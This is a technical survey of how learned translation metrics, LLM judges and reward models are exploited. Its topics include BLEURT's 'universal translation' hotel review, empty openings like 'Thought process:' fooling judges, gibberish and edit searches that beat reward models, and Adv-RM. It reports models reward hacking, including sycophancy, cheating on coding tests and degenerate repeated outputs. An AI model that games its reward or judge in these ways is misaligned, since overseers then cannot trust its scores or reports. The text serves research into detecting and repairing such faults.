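*Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (2020) describes a method similar to a recovery test for text. It uses gradients to find a text that a model judges equivalent to a given text, although the two are unrelated. Such a text is a bad tie, or nearly one. The method worked against models for paraphrase detection, document retrieval, response suggestion and summarisation. Because it looks for unrelated texts, whereas a recovery search may return a good paraphrase, its results show that bad high-scoring texts exist but not that ordinary optimisation would end at one.

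### Training translation models on the metrics

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained small translation models in the usual way, then fine-tuned a separate copy on each metric to see where ordinary optimisation would lead. They did this for six translation directions, between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish.

The fine-tuning method, minimum risk training, minimises the expected loss over the model's own translations:

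$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{(s,r)}\;\sum_{h\in C(s)} P(h\,|\,s;\theta)\,\Delta(h,r).$$

Here $C(s)$ is a set of candidate translations, $P$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to each, and $\Delta$ is a loss that falls as the metric's score rises. Suppose two candidates have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and losses 0.4 and 0.1. The risk is 0.31. Swapping the probabilities lowers it to 0.19, so training moves probability towards whichever candidates score well. The gradient passes through $P$, not the metric, which avoids the problem of discrete words. Yan and colleagues generated 12 candidates per sentence with beam search, which keeps the most probable partial translations at each step.

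They optimised six metrics. BERTScore matches words by their vectors in a language model. BARTScore uses the probability that a text generator would produce one text given the other. UniTE is a trained metric similar to COMET, and they tested it with and without the source sentence. For each run, they recorded how all the metrics had changed by the time the optimised one peaked. The table gives the changes for English to German, using the version of UniTE that takes only the candidate and the reference.

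| Metric optimised | Its own change | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | −3.0% | +1.7% | +13.4% |
| UniTE | +19.1% | −31.7% | −11.5% | −0.4% | +2.7% |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100.0% | −107.5% | +15.0% | −435.0% |
| BARTScore | +92.2% | −100.0% | −176.8% | −79.8% | −574.4% |

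A fall of more than 100% means that the score went from positive to negative. Under BLEURT and BARTScore, the translations had clearly collapsed. For translation out of English, Yan and colleagues used a version of BARTScore that compares the translation with the source sentence and ignores the reference. But BARTScore also did badly in the other three directions, where they used the version with a reference.

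### Universal translations

When Yan and colleagues read the BLEURT-trained model's translations, they found a German hotel review that praises the location and the helpful staff, then repeats both points in slightly different words. Two nearly identical versions of this review account for 1,075 of the model's 3,003 test translations, whatever the source sentence was about. Most BLEURT scores lie between 0 and 1, and the review scores 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues call a single text that scores well against many unrelated references a universal translation.

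The model's average BLEURT score rose by 15% as its translations turned into hotel reviews, so the reviews probably scored higher than many of the reasonable translations they replaced, despite being worse. Scoring each reference against itself would show whether the reviews also score higher than a perfect translation.

A tester who can't read German can still detect the collapse by measuring how varied the output is. The entropy of the sentence frequencies was 11.55 bits for the human references, which is what 3,003 different sentences would give. For the BLEURT-trained model it was 6.58 bits, equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences. A tester can measure this for a model trained on any metric, but it would miss a fault that leaves the sentences different from one another.

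In the German-to-English run with BARTScore, the most frequent outputs consisted of "Mallorca!" repeated many times. The two most common versions appeared 278 times.

BLEURT caused problems only when the model translated out of English. In those three directions, its score kept rising for 1,400 to 5,750 training steps, but into English it peaked within 550. COMET peaked within 800 steps in all six directions. An early peak may mean that the metric has no serious fault, or only that this method didn't find one. The model arrived at the hotel review partly because the English–German training data contained many similar reviews, so it was already likely to produce them. A translation model trained on parliamentary speeches might have found a different universal translation, or none.

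### Two proposed causes and a token-level remedy

Yan and colleagues attribute the hotel review to biased data. Sentences that appear often in the translation data are easy for the model to produce, which explains well how the search found the review. Yan and colleagues also suggest that BLEURT scores such sentences highly because its own training data came from related sources. This is more speculative, and retraining BLEURT without the reviews would test it.

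The paper attributes BARTScore's fault to its design, since a metric based on generation probabilities gives higher scores to text that is easy to generate. A simplified calculation shows how this can reward repetition. If each word of a good translation has a probability of 0.9, the average log-probability is about −0.105. After several repetitions of "Mallorca!", the next one might have a probability of 0.99 and so a log-probability of about −0.010, which is a better score. When the metric was reversed to measure how well the candidate predicts the reference, the model instead learned suffixes that it could add to a correct translation without lowering the score.

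Their main remedy adds the usual translation loss, which works token by token (a token is a word or part of one):

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MRT}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NLL}}.$$

The second term is the negative log-probability of the reference's tokens. A model that gives each token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 per token. A model that has switched to hotel reviews might give each token a probability of 0.01, giving a loss of 4.61 per token. With $\lambda$ at 0.4 or 0.6, training on BLEURT no longer collapsed. BLEU and BERTScore stayed steady while the trained metrics improved.

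This remedy restricts the optimiser and leaves BLEURT unchanged, like the diffusion model that kept an image search away from LIQE's bad optima. BLEURT would still score the review 0.87 against "123". Yan and colleagues also changed the objective by combining BLEURT with BERTScore or with COMET, and the entropy returned to 11.55 bits in both cases. Combining BLEURT with COMET raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%. But neither score is an independent check, because COMET was part of that objective and UniTE is built on the same language model as COMET. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a fault that all the metrics share.

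### Selecting translations with COMET

COMET looks fairly safe in those results, but an earlier study had found a fault that they could easily hide. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, left the translation model unchanged and used COMET to choose among its outputs. For each source sentence, they drew a set $C$ of 100 translations and scored each against all of them, with the other translations standing in for a reference:

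$$h^* = \arg\max_{h\in C}\; \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{h'\in C} m(s,h,h').$$

The selected translation is the one the metric scores as most similar to the whole set. In one German sentence, a musician left his band in 1970. The translation selected using COMET has 1980, while the one selected using chrF++, which compares short runs of characters and words, has the right year. In cases like this, most of the 100 translations had the correct number.

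Amrhein and Sennrich then counted such errors in translations of about 1,000 sentences in each direction between German and English. After a manual check, 4.4% of numbers were wrong in the translations selected by BLEU, 4.6% in those selected by chrF++, 7.2% in those selected by the 2020 version of COMET, and 16.6% in those selected by the 2021 version. People's names were also less accurate in the translations selected by COMET.

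The randomly drawn translations are often poor and are poor substitutes for a reference, so the selection method itself might be to blame. To check, Amrhein and Sennrich made single changes to ordinary machine translations and scored them with the 2020 version of COMET against two human references. The table shows the average change in score.

| Change | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
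| Replace one digit in a number | −0.041 | −0.019 |
| Replace a whole number | −0.111 | −0.079 |
| Replace a name | −0.212 | −0.173 |
| Replace a noun | −0.496 | −0.509 |
| Substitute an unrelated sentence | −1.907 | −2.055 |

COMET penalises a wrong digit, so if two translations are otherwise identical, the correct one normally scores higher. This is why an earlier evaluation that altered numbers in human translations found little wrong with it. But real candidates differ in many ways at once, and slightly better wording can outweigh a wrong year. In the original setup, which used 100 sampled translations in place of references, the scores of two good human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average, while a wrong digit lowered the score by only 0.024 for translations into English and 0.011 for translations into German.

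If a recovery test could edit every word freely, it might therefore end with the right number in the text, and COMET would pass. DISTS passed the same kind of test with images, even though it scores some bad images almost as high as good ones. The fault appears when the search must choose among imperfect outputs.

In the minimum risk study, BLEU fell by 14.8% when COMET was the objective. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model was using different words with the same meaning, but some of the fall could instead come from wrong numbers and names. Counting these errors in the output would have helped to tell the two explanations apart.

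Amrhein and Sennrich tried to repair COMET by retraining it on 640,000 ordinary examples plus about 61,000 altered translations, each with a wrong number or name and a lowered rating. With the largest rating reduction, the F1 score for matching numbers between the source and the selected translation (100 is perfect) rose from 90.3 to 92.7 into English and from 89.1 to 90.2 into German. In each direction, at least one of the two simpler metrics still did better. The retrained metric's correlation with human ratings of whole translation systems hardly changed, so this standard measure would have revealed neither the fault nor the improvement.

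### What later versions changed

Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *xCOMET*, responded to findings like these by making COMET mark individual errors as minor, major or critical. The marks produce a separate score,

$$1 - \frac{c_{\mathrm{minor}} + 5\,c_{\mathrm{major}} + 10\,c_{\mathrm{critical}}}{25},$$

with a minimum of zero, where each $c$ is a number of errors. This score has a weight of 2/9 in the final result. If xCOMET marks a wrong year as critical, the separate score falls by 0.4 and the final one by about 0.09, in addition to any fall in the other parts. The developers also added artificial errors to the training data, including unrelated sentences and phrases repeated up to ten times, which resemble the hotel review and "Mallorca!". They report that xCOMET identifies the vast majority of critical errors and hallucinations in their stress tests.

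MetricX-24 relies on similar artificial examples. Without them, and without a second set of human ratings, the main version ranked a real translation above an empty one in only 51% of test pairs, and above a fluent but unrelated sentence in 81%. With both, the figures rose to 97% and 99%. None of the artificial categories targets wrong numbers or names.

These are large improvements, but they were measured on prepared examples, which are a weaker test than optimisation. The 99% is rounded up from 98.7%, so about one unrelated sentence in 78 still beat the real translation. As far as anyone knows, most unrelated sentences didn't score well under BLEURT either, but training still led the model to repeat one that did.

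### Reward models that take a reference answer

Some recent reward models for language models also take a reference answer as input. The simplest is a general-purpose language model that receives a question, a reference answer and a response, and decides whether the response is correct. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a fault in this method when a training run collapsed. The model they were training had stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Thought process:" or "Solution", which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking correct.

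Like a universal translation, each of these empty phrases can pass against many different reference answers. On a benchmark covering many subjects, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" as the answer to 67% of questions. The rate was 73% for LLaMA3-70B, 29% for GPT-4o and 0.5% for Claude 4. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters accepted it only 12% of the time, so a larger judge isn't necessarily safer. Zhao and colleagues trained new judges with 20,000 extra examples of empty openings marked as wrong, and the new judges accepted almost none of the ten phrases they tried. The phrases were not in the training data, which is encouraging, but training another model against the new judges would be a stronger test.

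A similarity score can also go wrong when the reference is a list of points. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains a model to write critiques of responses and rewards it for matching human critiques. At first the reward was recall, the share of human points the model covered, and the model learned to write far too many critiques. The researchers switched to F1, which also counts the share of the model's critiques that match. Late in training, the model began repeating identical critiques while its final judgements got worse. Repetition can raise F1 if every copy counts as a match. For example, a model that covers one of four human points and adds three wrong ones has an F1 of 0.25, but writing the correct point nine times instead of once raises it to 0.375. The researchers then told the scoring model to check for repetition first.

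Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, built the most ambitious example, called POLAR. It first learns to recognise whether the same language model wrote two texts. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ come from one model and $b$ from another, training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,a_1,a_2) - r_\theta(x,a_1,b)\big),$$

where the first text after the prompt $x$ is the reference and the second is the candidate. POLAR then learns human preferences from sets of three ranked responses, with the best as the reference and the other two as candidates.

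When Dou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with POLAR, the model's average on 20 benchmarks rose from 47.4 to 56.3, compared with 49.6 when they used the best conventional reward model. Only part of this advantage comes from the reference. In a comparison without POLAR's pre-training, adding a reference raised the average from 57.6 to 59.5 with a small reward model and from 59.7 to 60.8 with a larger one. Imitating the reference answers directly worked much worse than training on POLAR's scores, so the scores add something beyond the answers themselves.

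Benchmark averages would reveal a collapse like the one with BLEURT, but they could miss bad responses that score best on only a few prompts. POLAR's training also doesn't ensure that the reference gets the best score, because $a_1$ and $a_2$ are written separately and a text is never deliberately compared with itself. A wrong answer in the same style as the reference might score very high.

No one appears to have published a full recovery test on a language reward model. POLAR would be a convenient subject. A tester could start from empty, unrelated and subtly wrong answers, search for higher scores against a fixed reference, and compare the resulting scores with the reference's own score. The test could also include correct answers in a very different style, to see whether POLAR ranks them below wrong answers that sound like the reference.

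A developer can also use a reference with a reward model that doesn't take one as input. *Echo-N1* (2025) compares two rewards for training a model for empathetic conversation, both based on a large reward model called WorldPM. The first is WorldPM's raw score, and the second is the predicted probability that the response is better than a fixed reference answer. Reward hacking began at around 3,000 training samples with the raw score and around 4,000 with the probability.

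If that probability comes from the difference between two scores, as in the Bradley–Terry model, comparing with the reference can't change which response ranks highest, because it subtracts the same amount from the score of every response to a prompt. It only reduces the benefit of raising a score that is already above the reference. Moving from two points above the reference to four adds two points to the raw score but raises the probability only from 0.88 to 0.98. That could explain why the problem appeared later but didn't go away.

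## Searching for bad answers that a reward model scores highly

Most language reward models take only a prompt and a response, so a search has no reference to recover. It can still look for bad winners, which here are bad answers that score higher than an answer people accept as good.

### Using reference answers as a bar

For each prompt $x_i$, the tester chooses a reference answer $y_i^{\mathrm{ref}}$, whose score serves as the bar. A search then looks for a response $y_i$ that scores higher, and someone who hasn't seen the scores decides which of the two answers is better. Over $N$ prompts, the fault rate is

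$$F = \frac{1}{N}\;\#\big\{\,i : r(x_i,y_i) > r(x_i,y_i^{\mathrm{ref}})\ \text{and}\ y_i\ \text{is the worse answer}\big\}.$$

Each prompt needs its own threshold, because all the scores for a prompt can shift by the same amount without changing the usual training loss. Suppose the reference responses for two prompts score 2 and 9. A response that scores 6 would beat the first reference and fall well short of the second, but a single threshold at their average of 5.5 would count it as a success on both prompts.

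An answer can outscore the reference without any fault in the reward model, because the reference is only one good answer and a better one should score higher. An answer can also outscore it by chance. If a language model writes the reference and 16 other answers in the same way, each of the 17 is equally likely to score highest, so at least one of the 16 beats the reference about 94% of the time, even under a perfect reward model.

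Responses that a reward model scores highly can include both good and bad answers. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined responses that a reward model had scored above 0.85. In a test of sycophancy, where a language model gives in to a user who is wrong, they found 32 genuine answers and 74 exploits. In a coding test that a model could pass by cheating, they found 2 genuine answers and 303 exploits. The score doesn't separate the two groups, so someone has to read the responses.

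Scoring three or four accepted answers to each prompt shows how much the score varies among good answers, and the highest of those scores gives a stricter threshold for a bad answer to beat. It's also worth checking whether the same winning text turns up on many prompts, as BLEURT's hotel review did.

The test needs two controls. The first is a set of ordinary responses from the starting model, because reward models also misrank many ordinary pairs. If the fault rate is 10% before the search and 12% after it, the search has added very little. The second control is random text. If random strings score higher than the reference responses, the reward model may give high scores to anything unfamiliar, or the tester may have formatted the prompts wrongly. Either problem can make bad answers score highly without a search.

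Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, optimised gibberish responses to 100 prompts to score highly on a reward model that had ranked first on RewardBench 2. The gibberish scored higher than GPT-5's reference answers in 97.6% of responses under one setting and 100% under another. Random text never did, so the high scores came from particular patterns that the search had found.

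### What each search can reach

If a search finds no bad answers with high scores, that is little evidence that none exist unless the search could have reached them. Search methods differ a lot in which answers they can reach and how many resources they need.

| Search | What it can find | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring every one-token answer | The true maximum, but only among one-token answers | 128,000 to 256,000 scores per prompt |
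| Best-of-n | Bad answers that the starting model already writes now and then | n responses per prompt, no training |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Bad answers that training drifts towards | A full training run |
| Small edits | Bad answers close to a given text | From one score per edit to more than 100,000 per answer |
| Guided decoding | Fluent bad answers, built one token at a time | Several scores for every token |
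| Seeking disagreement | Bad answers that a second reward model scores low | A full training run and a second reward model |

Only an exhaustive search is sure to find the highest-scoring answers. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) scored every token in the vocabularies of ten reward models as an answer to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. One small model's highest-scoring answers included "LOVE", "felicity" and "wonder", which are sensible. But models trained for much the same purpose ranked the tokens very differently. They also gave unduly low scores to words for some groups of people, a fault that a search for high scores would miss. Exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical for longer answers, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token answers.

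Best-of-n is the way to search longer answers that takes the least compute. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it as a Monte Carlo search for a high-reward output, and notes that a larger n makes it easier to find outputs that exploit the reward model's errors. Suppose a fault occurs in one response per thousand. Sixteen samples for a single prompt have a 1.6% chance of including it, but 16 samples for each of 100 prompts have about an 80% chance. Testers should keep every response and inspect the highest scorers across the whole set. They should also try several values of n, since *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cases in which stronger selection first improves answers and then makes them worse.

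Reinforcement learning can search further, because each update makes high-scoring responses more likely and the next round of sampling starts from there. After enough updates, the model may write responses it would almost never have written at the start. Developers will run this search anyway, so any fault it finds matters. But it can be a slow test, because good answers usually score well too, and a training run may improve the answers for a long time before it reaches a bad one.

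Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, avoid this by starting from a language model that tends to write bad answers. They train it on preference pairs with the labels swapped, then use the reward model to guide its choice of words. At each position $i$, the search considers the $k$ most likely next tokens and picks the token $t$ that maximises

$$r\big(x,[y_{<i},t]\big) + \alpha\,\log \pi^{-}(t \mid x,y_{<i}),$$

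where $y_{<i}$ is the answer so far and $\pi^{-}$ is the badly trained model. The first term raises the score, and the second keeps the text fluent. They count the result as a fault only if the answer is clearly bad and the reward model still scores it above the good one. Two other language models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4, check the first condition.

Guided decoding needs no reinforcement learning, but the reward model has to score unfinished answers even though it was trained on complete ones. The method was about as good at finding bad answers with high scores as randomly changing the text or asking a language model to alter particular attributes. It was clearly better than either at finding good answers that the reward model scores too low.

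### Small edits and the size of the search

The simplest edit test applies a fixed list of changes. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) makes 28 kinds of change to the prompts and answers in RewardBench, a widely used test set. These include paraphrasing text, adding typing errors and putting answers in quotation marks. Most changes affect the good and bad answers alike, so the ranking should stay the same and nobody needs to judge the quality again.

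One of their changes exposed a fault in the test set as well as in the reward models. In the mathematics problems, every correct answer put its final result in a box, and every wrong answer put it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. A fixed list of changes is easy to apply and interpret, but it can find only the kinds of fault that someone thought to include. Wu and colleagues expect that edits chosen for a particular reward model would reduce its accuracy further.

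In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) took 100 prompts, each with one good answer and three bad ones, and edited the bad answers until they outscored the good one. At each step, the search scored 256 edited versions and kept the best 16. It ran for up to 512 steps, so it could score up to 131,072 versions of one answer.

Random changes to characters and words succeeded for 93% of the bad answers against a reward model with 3 billion parameters. Swaps guided by the reward model's gradients succeeded for 95%, and swaps proposed by a language model succeeded for 99%, after about 49 steps on average. Tamber and colleagues didn't check whether the edited answers were still bad. A word swap could turn a wrong date into the right one, so the answer would deserve a higher score. But misspelled and duplicated words seldom improve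 an answer, so the random changes probably exposed real faults in the reward model for close to 93% of the bad answers.

Tamber and colleagues warn that a smaller search budget would have made the reward model look more robust than it was. In their tests on good answers, inserting a random unrelated sentence raised the score only 2.3% of the time. But if every answer were equally vulnerable, a search that tried 100 such sentences would find one that raised the score for about 90% of answers. With a very large budget, almost every reward model fails, so the number of edits needed becomes the more useful measure. After retraining against several kinds of edit, the reward model still failed for 97% of the bad answers under the language model's swaps, but the search needed about 83 steps instead of 49.

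The starting text matters as much as the search budget. A search that starts from a bad answer only has to raise the answer's score, while one that starts from a good answer has to make it much worse without lowering its score. Swapping in a few synonyms rarely does that.

### Adv-RM, a search for disagreement

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the score without caring whether the answers are good or bad. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, changed the objective so that it favours bad ones. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models. It trains a language model to write answers that the target, $R_1$, scores above average and the second reward model, $R_2$, scores as low as possible:

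$$\max\; \mathbb{E}\big[R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad R_1(x,y) > T(x).$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that the target gives to the starting model's answers to the same prompt. In practice, each answer earns

$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x),\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The constant $C$ is large enough that any answer below the threshold earns less than any answer above it. An answer below the threshold can therefore improve only by scoring higher on the target. Bukharin and colleagues scale both reward models' scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and try 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$.

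Suppose $\lambda$ is 10 and the threshold is 0. An answer that scores 0.5 on the target and −2 on the second reward model gets a reward of 20.5, while one that scores 2 and 1 gets −8, even though the target scores it higher. Once an answer is above the threshold, lowering the second score by one point increases the reward ten times as much as raising the target's score by one point. Adv-RM therefore searches for the worst answers that the target still rates above average, rather than the target's highest-scoring answers. It uses strong disagreement between the reward models as a sign of low quality.

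This makes Adv-RM good at finding errors, but it only requires an answer to beat the starting model's average answer, which may be mediocre. Such an answer could still score below a carefully written reference. The result also doesn't prove that ordinary training would ever produce the same answers.

#### Success rates in a synthetic test

To measure success without asking people, Bukharin and colleagues used a gold reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, to stand in for the true objective. They relabeled a preference dataset with it and trained two smaller reward models on the result, one as the target and the other as the second reward model. These two models differed only in the order of their training data.

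Under the standard criterion, an attack succeeds if it produces two answers that the target and the gold model rank in opposite orders. This can happen by chance when the answers are similar. The strict criterion uses z-scores, which give an answer's distance in standard deviations from the starting model's average for the same prompt:

$$Z_{R_1}(y) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad Z_{\mathrm{gold}}(y) < -1.96.$$

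The target model must score the answer above average, and the gold model must score it far below average. Bukharin and colleagues describe "far below average" as the bottom 5% of answers, though for a normal distribution it is the bottom 2.5%. The table gives the success rates on prompts that Adv-RM had not trained on.

| Search | Standard criterion | Strict criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent answers to other prompts | 0% | 0% |
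| Rewriting in another style | 0% | 0% |
| Synonym swaps | 18.8% | 0% |
| Ordinary over-optimisation | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Adv-RM | 100% | 100% |

On the training prompts, Adv-RM succeeded 99.3% of the time by the standard criterion and 92.9% by the strict one. Answers to other prompts, like random text, are a useful control because they show that the target doesn't give an answer a high score just because it doesn't fit the prompt.

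To produce ordinary over-optimisation, Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model on the target's score for 150 steps, three times the number that gave the best results. Many of its answers were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. That kind of decline doesn't count under the strict criterion, so the 1.3% figure doesn't show that the training was harmless. Longer training might also have produced worse answers.

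Differences in setup may explain why synonym swaps succeeded less often than the edit searches by Tamber and colleagues, which almost always succeeded. The swaps started from the language model's ordinary answers and had at most 100 attempts at each to produce an answer near the bottom of the gold model's range. Tamber and colleagues started from bad answers and allowed over a thousand times as many attempts. Together, the results suggest that small edits are a poor way to create bad answers but a good way to raise the scores of existing ones.

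Adv-RM's strict success rate on the training prompts fell from 92.9% to 73.3% without its final filter, which keeps only answers with unusually strong disagreement. The rate was 16.4% when the two reward models had equal weight, and zero without the threshold. A tester who simply maximised the difference between two reward models could therefore find few bad answers because the search was badly designed, and be wrongly reassured about the reward model.

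#### Faults in three leading reward models

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. Four people judged 50 samples for each method without knowing which method had produced them. In the table, an attack succeeds if the reward model prefers one answer and the people prefer the other.

| Reward model | Fault that Adv-RM found | Adv-RM | Ordinary over-optimisation | Synonym swaps |
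|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | High scores for repeating the prompt | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | High scores for long text with gibberish in the middle | 83% | 24% | 13% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | High scores for text without punctuation | 79% | 18% | 18% |

The standard errors are about 5 to 6 points, so Adv-RM's lead is far too large to be chance. The results still depend on the judge. For the 70B model, people confirmed 83% of Adv-RM's attacks, while the language model Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the same answers can also fool a language model acting as judge.

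The largest of the three reward models was not much harder to attack than the 70B one, and each had its own fault. Answers that fooled one of the Nemotron models didn't fool the other and transferred only weakly to Skywork. A tester therefore has to run the search again for each new reward model instead of reusing bad answers found for an old one.

Once a search has found a batch of bad answers, someone still has to work out what they have in common. This is easy when they all lack punctuation but harder when the fault is in their tone. To find such patterns, *RewardExplainer* (2026) changes one feature of an answer at a time and measures the effect on the score. It names six possible faults, including a preference for redundant elaboration, for prestigious language and for uncertainty expressed in numbers. Developers can use these descriptions to decide what kind of training data to add.

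### Retraining on the answers found

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues pair each bad answer with one of the starting model's ordinary answers that scores above average. They label the ordinary answer as preferred, add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, and train a new reward model from scratch. They then repeat the search, which no longer succeeds after two rounds.

No person checks the labels. This saves money, but the method then relies on the bad answers being bad. In the test of the 340B model, people disagreed with the label in about a fifth of the attacks. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the bad answers were too similar to one another and the reward model overfitted to them.

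The repaired reward models were more useful for training. In the experiments with real preference data, language models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model. In the synthetic test, where the gold model could measure quality, the best result improved only slightly, and the main benefit was that quality didn't decline afterwards. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed, rising from 83.3% to 84.0%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have seen little reason to make the repair.

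The whole process took 672 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 processors, compared with 224 for conventional training of a reward model and a language model. Most of the extra compute went to the search, which used about 192 GPU-hours per round, the same as an ordinary run of reinforcement learning. A developer with enough compute to train on a reward model once therefore usually has enough to run one round of the search first.

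Pathmanathan and Huang also retrained their reward models on the answers their guided search found, which increased the number of preference pairs by about 10%. The new models were more robust on average to padding, repetition and misspelling, but slightly less robust to capital letters. Their accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so these drops amount to three and nine pairs and could easily be due to chance.

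Adv-RM searches for answers on which two reward models disagree, so it isn't directed towards bad answers that both score highly. Retraining can't fix this. Beigi and colleagues compared Adv-RM with their own search and with conventional training, using Llama-3.1-8B. In their search, a language model tries to raise the score while a detector learns to recognise its exploits.

| | Sycophancy | Cheating on coding tests |
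|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Conventional reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Retrained on Adv-RM's answers | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Retrained on answers from their own search | 43.1% | 32.3% |

Retraining on Adv-RM's answers removed much of the damage, but cheating remained nearly ten times as common as before reinforcement learning. Beigi and colleagues think this is because both reward models had learned the same biases from the same data. For example, if people often preferred answers that agreed with them, both models would reward flattery. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison needs independent confirmation because it comes from the developers of a rival method. Training the second reward model on different preferences would be a sensible precaution in any case, although people who share a bias could pass it on to both datasets.

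## Measuring how proxy and quality part as pressure rises

A search such as Adv-RM can show that a reward model gives high scores to some bad answers, but not how much ordinary optimisation it takes to reach them. To measure that, a tester raises optimisation pressure in steps and records the proxy score and a separate measure of quality at each step.

Measuring quality only at the end of training can mislead. Suppose quality starts at 0, rises to 1 and falls back to 0. A tester who compares only the first and last models would conclude that training had not improved quality, although stopping halfway would have given a much better model. The endpoint can also reverse a comparison between reward models. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained one copy of a story-writing model on the verdicts of a fine-tuned judge and another on the verdicts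 of the same judge before fine-tuning. After 460 steps the second copy had the higher quality rating, 542 against 501, but the first had earlier reached 803, which the second never matched.

### A scale for optimisation pressure

The number of training steps is a poor measure of pressure, because a step can be large or small. Researchers usually measure how far the optimised model $\pi$ has moved from the starting model $\pi_0$ by the KL divergence,

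$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\,|\,x)}{\pi_0(y\,|\,x)}\right],$$

averaged over prompts. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. An unchanged model has a KL divergence of 0. A model that always gives one answer, which the starting model gave once in a thousand attempts, has moved by ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats.

Best-of-n needs no such measurement, because a formula gives its KL divergence. Let $u$ be the share of the starting model's responses that score below a given response. If no two responses tie and no single response has a positive probability, $u$ is evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the best of $n$ responses has density $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is then exactly

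$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du \;=\; \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This comes to about 1.84 nats at n = 16, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000. At large n, each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples.

Real language models give each response a positive probability, so Wahi presents the formula as an upper bound. It is close for long responses, each of which is very unlikely, but can be much too high for short ones. If the highest-scoring answer has a probability of 0.005, best-of-n can never move more than ln 200, or 5.3 nats, from the original model, yet the formula gives 7.3 at n = 4,096.

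A tester can get the best-of-n curve from one pool of responses. If four responses are ranked by proxy score, best-of-2 selects the top one from three of the six possible pairs, the second from two and the third from one. If the qualities of these three are $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, the expected quality at n = 2 is therefore $(3q_1 + 2q_2 + q_3)/6$. The same method works for any n up to the size of the pool.

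### The gold reward model and its two curves

Plotting a smooth curve requires many quality judgements, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the score of one large reward model as the true objective. This gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from earlier work on human preferences. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as better. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of the pairs, and tracked the gold score as they optimised a language model against each proxy. The later synthetic tests by Wen, Bukharin and their colleagues follow the same design.

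Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that the starting model averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the gold score followed one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning with PPO:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\ln d).$$

Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first and $\beta$ sets how soon the proxy's errors overtake the gains. Both values depend on the method and the reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve is infinitely steep at $d = 0$, so it can't be accurate very near that point.

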